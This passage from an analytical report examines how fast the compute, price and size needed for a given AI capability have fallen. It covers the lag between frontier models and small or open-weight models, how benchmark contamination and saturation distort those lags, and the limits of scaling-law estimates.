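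Better technology accounts for only part of this fall in prices. A company that charges well above its costs can cut prices when a rival appears, without changing the model. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. These prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. Dividing the declines for all models by these figures leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME.

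Hardware also gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing the yearly fall in price by this factor leaves 3.2 on one test and 3.3 on the other. They attribute the remaining factor of about three a year to progress in algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

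The estimated fall in price depends a good deal on which models the fit includes. When it includes every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, and not only those that no earlier model had beaten, the price of a given score fell just 1.2-fold a year before any correction for hardware, with an interval that includes no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues defend using only the unbeaten models, arguing that many developers aim at other things, such as speed, and that a sensible buyer picks the cheapest model that does the job. That is reasonable for forecasting the best available price, but such a fit, like the Densing Law's fit to record-setters, would tend to show a decline even if typical models made no progress.

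They found the same unevenness as Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Part of the reason may be that the first model to reach a new score is often very expensive, so its successors can be much cheaper. Once a score has been cheap to reach for years, the price has little room left to fall. A forecaster who applies the 31-fold rate for two years assumes that the initial steep fall in price will continue at the same rate.

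In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a later estimate, that the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token limits. This is closer to what buyers care about than the price per token, since they can often choose between a large model with brief reasoning and a small one with long reasoning.

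### A slower fall across the whole market

All these figures describe the cheapest models at a given level. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, asks how fast prices fell across all the text and code models on sale, as a statistical office would if it wanted to correct inflation figures for quality. He collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and built a capability scale much like that of Ho and colleagues. His regression explains the logarithm of each price by the model's capability and the month:

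ln(p) = α + β × θ + δ_t

Here θ is capability and δ_t is the effect of month t. The month-to-month change in δ_t is the change in price at constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold, or 0.51 in natural logarithms), far less than in the other estimates. Posted prices rose slightly, and the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

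Averaging over the market doesn't account for all of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above each of two fixed capability levels, and found yearly falls of 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold, so the dates must also matter. The index fell in steps when particular models arrived, and half of the change came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for much of the February step and GPT-5 nano for much of the September one. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series one month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu writes that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast of later months.

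He also found a weakness that matters for anyone using a combined capability scale. Ten tests link the older models on his scale to the newer ones, and the results on six of them looked as if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. The estimated yearly fall dropped to 0.34 in his main specification and from 0.89 to 0.38 in another. Estimates of training compute on a common scale also depend on the distances between models, so agreement on the ranking doesn't guarantee that the estimated rate is right.

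For the price of a finished task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result turns on the time window and the form of the index:

| Months covered | Change per year in the price of a task | 95% interval, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise | −0.16 to +1.75 |
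| March 2026 to July 2026 | 38% fall | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version because Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply those counts to all earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

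### Does the cost of a new ability persist?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress carries a recurring cost. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In Epoch AI's restatement of his argument, this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Unlike training, these outputs cost money each time someone uses the model.

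Ord adds that reinforcement learning itself is a poor use of compute, based on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first through training would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (100 × 100).

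In Epoch AI's reply, Denain accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain puts the general trend very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower rate.

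He is less sure of this than the dollar figures alone would justify. He expects that models below some number of parameters are too small for strong general abilities, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on the benchmarks researchers use to calculate the fall in costs.

Denain objects to the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and the charts contain few points. Methods have probably improved since then. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one.

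Ord and Denain disagree less than they appear to, because Ord is concerned with the newest abilities and Denain with any ability once it has been around for a while. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Users who always want the best model will therefore keep facing high costs, which those who can wait a year or two will mostly avoid.

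A frontier model can still be worth buying after a steep rise in its cost per task, if a person would cost more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It compares these costs with human wages, using tasks of a length that a model completes half the time. On those tasks, current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen as models improved.

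### What the rates imply for model size

The table gives yearly factors of decline, so a factor of 6 means that the requirement falls to a sixth in one year.

| Estimate | What falls | What stays fixed | Data window | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute | Level of performance | 2012 to 2023 | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training compute | Capability on a scale from 38 tests | 2023 to 2025 | About 6 (1 to 50) |
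| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Training compute | Band on the same scale | 2023 to 2025 | Median about 10 (2 to 400) |
| Direct method on Artificial Analysis scores | Training compute | Minimum score on the index | March 2023 to September 2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI, as Zhu summarises it | Price per token | Score on one test | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
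| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a test run | Score on one test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same, without competition and hardware | Score on one test | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Price of the cheapest route to a result | Level of performance | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Zhu, per token | Price per token across the market | Estimated capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across methods) |
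| Zhu, per task | Price of a finished task | Estimated capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | No clear direction |

None of these factors can be used directly to forecast model size. The prices are the least suitable, since they can fall while the number of parameters stays the same. Even the adjusted threefold figure includes savings from mixture-of-experts designs, which don't reduce the memory a model needs.

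Training compute is more closely related to model size. It is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so if developers keep the ratio of D to N constant, compute grows with the square of N. A sixfold fall in the compute needed then allows a model √6, or about 2.4, times smaller. Falls of 16-fold and 57-fold allow models 4 and 7.5 times smaller. The Densing Law's fall in size, about 11-fold a year, would correspond to a fall in compute of well over 100-fold, more than any central estimate above.

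The ratio has not stayed constant, though. Developers overtrain small models, so size can fall faster than the square-root rule suggests. With mixture-of-experts models, the number of stored parameters can instead fall more slowly than the rule suggests. Between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, training compute fell about tenfold, which under the rule implies a 3.2-fold fall in size. Active parameters fell 24-fold, from 72 billion to 3 billion, while stored parameters fell only 2.4-fold, to 30 billion.

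Whether a model will fit on a 32 GB card, as in Osman's question, depends on its stored parameters, so a forecast of this kind should start from measured falls in parameter counts. The compute estimates are a useful cross-check. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls 5-fold to 20-fold a year and the ratio of training text to parameters stays the same, a dense model with that capability would shrink between 2.2-fold and 4.5-fold a year. Anyone who predicts a much faster decline should be able to say how much of it comes from longer training.

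## How long after a large model does a small one match it, and does the match hold outside public tests?

The lag between large and small models is simpler to measure than the rate at which size, compute or price falls, because it requires only two release dates and no fitted curve. On public tests with fixed answers, models of up to 40 billion parameters have mostly matched large ones in six to nine months. The lag seems to be longer, perhaps a year or more, on work that developers can't prepare for.

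### Four measures on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI published a study of models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch assumed 4 bits per parameter and texts of about 8,000 tokens, which gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. For each of four measures, Epoch fitted one straight line to the best scores of small open models over time and another to the best scores of any model. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

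| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined into one score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Ratings from people who vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the four results are not independent. Together they show that small models trailed large ones by about seven months on questions with fixed answers, and by about a year in users' opinion.

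Individual pairs of models from the same data show how much the lag varies around these averages. In each row, the large model was the first in the data to reach the score, and the small model was the first within the size limit to match or beat it.

| Measure and score | First large model | First small model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 47% | Claude 3 Opus, February 29, 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B, September 17, 2024 | 6.6 months |
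| GPQA Diamond, 62% | o1-mini on its high setting, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 22, 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, 52 | o1, December 5, 2024 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 29, 2025 | 7.8 months |
| LM Arena, 1,322 | Claude 3 Opus, February 29, 2024 | QwQ-32B, March 6, 2025 | 12.2 months |

Qwen2.5-32B matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on public tests 6.6 months after Opus came out. It equalled Opus on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, with both scoring 70% on MMLU-Pro, and beat it by two points on the index. No small model matched Opus's user rating on Arena until almost twice as long had passed. Qwen2.5-32B has no Arena rating in the data, so it may have matched Opus there sooner, but a version tuned for programming, released two months later, was still 51 points short.

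The shortest lag in the table belongs to a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own much larger R1. In another case, no small model had yet matched the large one when the study appeared. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and the best small model, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG, had reached 74% by July 2025. One point on that test is about two questions, so about two more correct answers from EXAONE would have made the lag seven months instead of more than eight.

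The Arena ratings also show why nobody should extend such trends very far. Small models gained about 125 points a year and frontier models about 80. In August 2025, the best small model was 79 points behind the best model overall. If both trends continued, small models would catch up after about 21 months, in the spring of 2027, and then overtake the frontier, which is impossible because the frontier consists of the best models of any size.

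Epoch AI's size limit is generous for models that reason at length. Reasoning models of 2025 could write 20,000 tokens on average, and the record of the text then takes about 15 gibibytes of the card's memory instead of 6.6. By Epoch AI's formula, that lowers the limit for an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The effect is smaller for models whose design needs less memory for this record.

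### Did small models catch up with GPT-5 on time?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, about a week before Epoch AI's study appeared, so GPT-5 makes a good out-of-sample test. A lag of 6 to 12 months implied that a model of at most 40 billion parameters would match it between February and August 2026. The average lag on the Artificial Analysis index implied a match in mid-February.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported the first matches in April 2026. GPT-5's score depends on how long it is set to reason. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 on its medium setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 on low. Alibaba had released the Qwen3.5 series in February, so the lag behind the medium setting was between six and seven months.

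Small models took a little longer to match GPT-5's best setting. Design for Online repeats Artificial Analysis's scores on two pages. *OpenAI* gives 44.6 for GPT-5, presumably on its high setting, and *Qwen* gives 45.8 for Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026. That is a lag of eight to nine months. This result is less certain than the first because the figures are second-hand, the Qwen score was preliminary, and the match depends on both scores coming from the same version of the index, as they appear to.

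The forecast came true on this index. The success is more impressive because Artificial Analysis had in the meantime replaced several tests that the best models had largely mastered. This lowered GPT-5's score from 69 on the version in Epoch AI's data to about 45 on the later version, but small models still caught up within the predicted range.

The result is less clear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many tests on one scale. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scores 144.9, below OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which came out ten months before the Qwen model. But the interval around Qwen's score, 141 to 151, includes GPT-5's score. The Qwen model also uses only 3 billion active parameters, and it scored five points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than the dense 27-billion-parameter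 model in the same family. Gemma 4 31B is in the table without an overall score. So the ECI data don't show whether the best small models had matched GPT-5 by May 2026.

Anyone who repeats this check with newer models has to use one version of one index. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GPT-5 (High)* reports that GPT-5 has since fallen to 23 points on a later version. Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 34 on version 4.3.2 but only 20 on version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. GPT-5's 23 is well below the 34 but slightly above the 20, and neither comparison is valid unless both models took the same tests.

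The tested model also differs from the one that runs on a gaming card. Artificial Analysis notes that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B fit on a professional card with 80 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but need quantization to run on a laptop. If a score comes from the 16-bit model, rounding errors from quantization probably make the lag for a 4-bit copy at home somewhat longer than calculated.

### Open models of any size

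The shorter lag of three or four months that writers often quote is for open-weight models of any size, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind the frontier of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months since January 2026.

To get the later figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on the ECI. This rule is lenient because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many resamples of the test scores. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

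On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the lag is similar or longer. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open model trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of earlier open models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months.

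The estimated lag for GLM-5.2 depends heavily on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a lag of 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same level in March. On the ECI, Epoch AI's May table gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 153.5, and a later table gives GLM-5.2 a slightly lower 152.7, so GLM-5.2 had not quite caught up after seven months. The two tables come from separate fits and the intervals are wide, but 3.4 months is clearly a low estimate for this model.

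These lags don't measure the lag of small models, because the best open models are among the largest in existence. At the end of April 2026, the three highest-scoring open models on the index each had a trillion parameters or more, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters need 500 GB of memory, almost as much as sixteen RTX 5090 cards have. Kimi K2.6, one of the three, needs at least that much even though only 32 billion of its parameters are active.

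The best small open model can at most equal the best open model, so small open models lag closed ones by at least as much as open models overall do. In mid-April 2026, the best closed models scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model of any size was 6 points behind at 51, and the best with fewer than 32 billion parameters, the size a gaming card can run, was 15 points behind at 42.

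### The same models on public and private tests

The lags on fixed tests described so far are based mostly on public questions. A 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks tested whether this affects the lag. Nine benchmarks were public, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench, and eight were private or mostly private, including FrontierMath and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

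The method sets thresholds on each test, usually at every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on January 20, 2025, so each of those gaps is 4.3 months. If the same pair of models accounts for several thresholds on one test, the gap is counted only once. This left about 110 gaps.

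The analysts date each gap by the open model's release, which keeps the results comparable over time. If they used the closed model's release, the most recent gaps in the data would all be short, because longer ones would not have closed yet. However, an open model that passes several thresholds at once also closes old gaps. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one threshold when it seemed to be less than that behind the frontier, and was told that it had closed an old gap. The results therefore run higher than a lag that counts only the latest closed model an open one has matched.

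Several other objections concern the private tests:

- To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes degrades a model slightly. That would make open models look worse on private tests in particular.
- Testers usually run more closed models than open ones. The first model to cross a threshold often had some luck, and closed models get more chances to be lucky.
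- The private tests are not perfectly private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers ran closed models on their servers. Both problems favour closed models and would widen the gap.
- Important models are missing from many tests. The analysts left out a threshold if an untested model had probably crossed it earlier. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first round of these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them.

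Each of these could make the private gap look larger than it is. Developers themselves reported many of the scores on the older public tests, and they tend to report slightly higher numbers than outside testers do, which would make the public gap look shorter than it is.

The difference could also arise because the private tests cover other kinds of work, such as very hard mathematics, unusual puzzles and long tasks. All three tests in the "reasoning" category, which had the largest gap, were private. Open models may do worse on private tests because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that kind of work, and the study can't separate the two. This makes little difference to a forecaster, since under either explanation the lag on public tests underestimates the lag on unfamiliar work.

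The study also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The evidence for this is weaker. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. AISI also found that the gap narrowed on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's figure rose from three to four months, which fits the study's finding, but the rise is small. The private tests may also lack recent open models that would shorten the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 in a test run by CAISI. An official score near that level would have added some gaps of about five months, but the analysts left the result out because CAISI's set-up gave other models lower scores than the official one did.

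### How a public test can flatter a later model

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training text. This can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions on websites and developers collect training text from the web. Contamination can raise any model's score, but it tends to shorten the measured lag between a large model and a later small one, because the questions have had more time to get into the later model's training text. Zhu's finding that newer models seemed to have been trained on the questions from six of ten tests fits this pattern.

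A little contamination can change a lag by months. Suppose that a small model released on September 17, 2024 could solve 42% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions without memorised answers, and that it had also memorised the answers to 17 questions.

1. It gets the 17 memorised questions right.
2. It solves 42% of the other 181, or about 76.
3. Its score is 93 out of 198, or 47%.

Suppose a small model had the release date and 47% score of Qwen2.5-32B, but would have scored only 42% without seventeen leaked answers. At 47%, it matches Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, a lag of 6.6 months. At 42%, it would only match a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, a lag of 10.4 months, so the leak would hide almost four months of the lag. Nothing in Epoch AI's data shows that Qwen2.5-32B itself had seen the questions.

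Developers can also raise a score without having seen the test questions, by generating thousands of practice problems in the style of the test, training on them, and releasing whichever version of the model does best. Some of the gain is real skill at that kind of problem, but it may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Keeping the questions private gives only partial protection, because developers still know what kinds of tasks testers like to set. Developers also prefer to train on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and the same tasks make convenient benchmarks. The lag in everyday work could therefore be even longer than the lag on private tests.

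Saturation produces a different kind of false match, and the scale that Ho and colleagues use shows how large the effect can be. Take a large model that is two units more capable than a small one, with a slope of 1:

| Difficulty of the test | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the small model's level | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| Two units easier | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
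| Four units easier | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

The large model is just as far ahead in the last row as in the first. In practice the difference may disappear altogether, because most tests contain a few faulty questions that even a perfect model gets wrong.

A saturated test can still give a correct lag for the past, such as the time between the first large model and the first small model to score 60%. But it is a poor guide to how far small models are behind today's frontier. Qwen3.6 27B scored 94.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of conversations with customers, so a larger model can beat it by at most 5.8 points. The version of the index on which Qwen3.8 27B scored 34 no longer includes that test.

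The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that it took 1.8 trillion parameters to reach GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, an old coding test, and only 4 billion 23 months later, a "450x compression". That would be a halving every 2.6 months, faster than the Densing Law. He concludes that a phone will run today's frontier models before its owner replaces it. But strong models already scored around 90% on HumanEval in 2024. The starting size is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's data lists 1.8 trillion parameters for the older GPT-4. The comparison shows that a very small model can now write short programs well, but not that the size needed for GPT-4o's other abilities has fallen 450-fold.

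### Small models on newer tests

The study of 17 benchmarks did not separate small open models from large ones. For small models, the best recent evidence comes from changes to the Artificial Analysis index. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its highest setting and one point less than GLM-5.2. Luna had come out one month earlier and GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Osman had predicted that a gaming card would run the equivalent of GLM-5.2 by late 2027, but within weeks of his talk a model that fits on the card nearly matched GLM-5.2 on this index.

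Qwen3.8 27B lost its tie with Luna when Artificial Analysis revised the index and added tests of office work and business automation. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Luna 37 points and Qwen3.8 27B 34, though Qwen still beat Luna run two settings lower (32 points). On rented servers, Qwen cost $0.82 per task, compared with $0.18 for Luna on its highest setting, partly because Qwen wrote more tokens. Luna's size is unknown and it is not OpenAI's largest model, so this comparison is weak evidence about the lag behind the frontier.

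Two models with the same total score can also differ widely on the parts that make it up. When Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's total in April, it was well ahead on tasks that require several steps of action (55 to 46) and far behind on factual knowledge. A newer index with a different mix of tests could put either model ahead, even if nobody had trained on the old questions.

The gap between public and private tests gives a rough estimate of how much longer small models lag once the effect of familiar tests is removed. For open models of all sizes, the lag was five months on public tests and about four months longer on private ones, or about 1.8 times as long. If the lag for small models grows similarly, their seven months on public tests would become 11 months with the same absolute increase, or nearly 13 with the same proportional increase. The Arena lag of 12.4 months falls in this range.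 It is partly independent evidence because users mostly write their own questions, although their votes depend on more than whether answers are correct.

The same correction would increase the lag behind GPT-5 from 6–9 months to roughly 10–16. By that estimate, a small model would match GPT-5 on unfamiliar work between the summer and the end of 2026. Testers could check this by running GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 27B on the same unpublished questions.

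## What makes small models improve, and where does each cause run out?

Small models have trailed large ones by a fairly steady margin because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each parameter. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that these methods, or new ones, will keep producing gains at the same pace. But some methods are near their limits, some work only once, and some reduce one resource requirement by increasing another.

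### More training text

Xiao and colleagues credit much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner training sets. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. About 20 tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but Meta used nearly 1,900 for Llama-3-8B. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*).

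In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) of Princeton University trained models of four sizes on the same collection of web text. Their results show that training on more text can make up for a model's smaller size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens averaged 43.2% on 15 tests, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens averaged 42.9%. The two predicted unseen text about equally well, but the smaller model took 2.7 times as much compute to train.

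Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how far this exchange can go. Suppose a developer wants a 7-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

1. The large model's penalty for limited size is 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34, or 0.0835. Its penalty for limited text is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.1632. With E added, its loss is about 1.94.
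2. The small model's size penalty is 0.1827, so its text penalty has to fall to 0.0640.
3. That takes (410.7/0.0640)^(1/0.28) tokens, or about 39.6 trillion, 28 times as many as the large model had.
4. Training compute, at 6 × N × D, is 2.8 times that of the large model.

Each token the small model generates then takes a tenth of the computation, but the amount of training text needed rises steeply as the model shrinks further. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about 1,000 trillion tokens, and below about 2.9 billion parameters no amount of text would be enough.

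These constants turn out to be wrong. At Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions, and that their fitting program had stopped too early. Repeating the example with the unrounded constants and with the new fit gives quite different answers:

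| Constants | Loss of the 70-billion model | Text the 7-billion model needs | Training compute, compared with the large model | Smallest possible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.94 | 39.6 trillion tokens | 2.8 times | 2.9 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.92 | 106 trillion tokens | 7.6 times | 3.9 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | No amount is enough | – | 10.7 billion |

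With the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the 7-billion-parameter model can never match the large one, however much data it is trained on. A 20-billion-parameter model still could, but it would need about 16 trillion tokens and 3.3 times the large model's training compute.

Even the corrected floor is very uncertain, because it depends on the gap between the target loss and E. That gap is only 0.157 here, and E alone has a standard error of 0.03. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed one, for constants that fit at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a given loss. Calculating a floor means extrapolating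 even further, to an infinite supply of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text, but that advice doesn't depend on extrapolating to such extremes.

The floor also applies only to a fixed recipe of architecture and training text. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores slightly higher on MMLU than Chinchilla, although the corrected constants imply that matching Chinchilla's loss takes at least 10.7 billion. This suggests that a newer recipe can get below an older recipe's floor, though MMLU scores don't measure loss directly and Phi-3-mini may have benefited from leaked questions.

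For a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, like Alibaba's, longer training alone could help only as much as making the model 1.5 to 4 times larger, even with unlimited text and compute. With the corrected constants, unlimited training would make it as good as a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens. With the original rounded constants, it would be as good as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens.

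### The effect of long training on later tuning

After pre-training, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions before releasing it. Very long pre-training can make this tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had saved copies throughout its training. They tuned each copy in the same way and compared the results.

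Before tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had brought no benefit once the model was tuned.

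Springer and colleagues attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change as training continues. They found that adding the same amount of random noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Tuning also changes the parameters, so it erases more of what a long-trained model has learned. Early in training, the model improves faster than this damage grows, but later the damage grows faster.

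It isn't clear how much this limits real products. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and in OLMo-1B the effect began at about 2,500. Alibaba trained its 1.7-billion-parameter model on over 20,000 tokens per parameter, and the tuned version was still useful, though a shorter run might have produced a better one.

Developers can also reduce the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace part of the sensitivity to the common practice of shrinking the training steps toward the end of pre-training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when developers move gradually from pre-training to tuning, or keep mixing in some of the old text. At Carnegie Mellon University, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in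 *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion tokens, on top of 4 trillion, with a method that favours parameters that can change slightly with little harm. The model lost 31% less of its earlier ability when they tuned it on mathematics. The problem looks more like a flaw in common practice than a hard limit, at least for models of about a billion parameters, which provide most of the evidence.

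### Better text and synthetic text

Training a model on more text brings its error closer to a floor, which better text can lower. Developers improve the text by filtering out the worst of it, changing the mix of subjects, and using other models to write more.

Alibaba did all of this for Qwen3. It used one model to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean up the result, which added trillions of tokens. It generated trillions more as textbooks, exercises and code, using older Qwen models that specialised in mathematics and programming. It labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other features, and chose the mixture by experimenting on small models. After the general phase of training, it trained the models on about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, code and synthetic text.

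By the team's own tests, each Qwen3 model roughly equals a Qwen2.5 model about twice its size, before any tuning:

| Qwen3 model | Comparable Qwen2.5 model | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3 billion | 1.8-fold |
| 4 billion | 7 billion | 1.8-fold |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | 1.8-fold |
| 14 billion | 32 billion | 2.3-fold |
| 32 billion | 72 billion | 2.3-fold |

The two generations are about seven and a half months apart, so these reductions imply a halving time of six to nine months. That is about half as fast as the Densing Law predicts, even though the developer had good reason to present its progress favourably.

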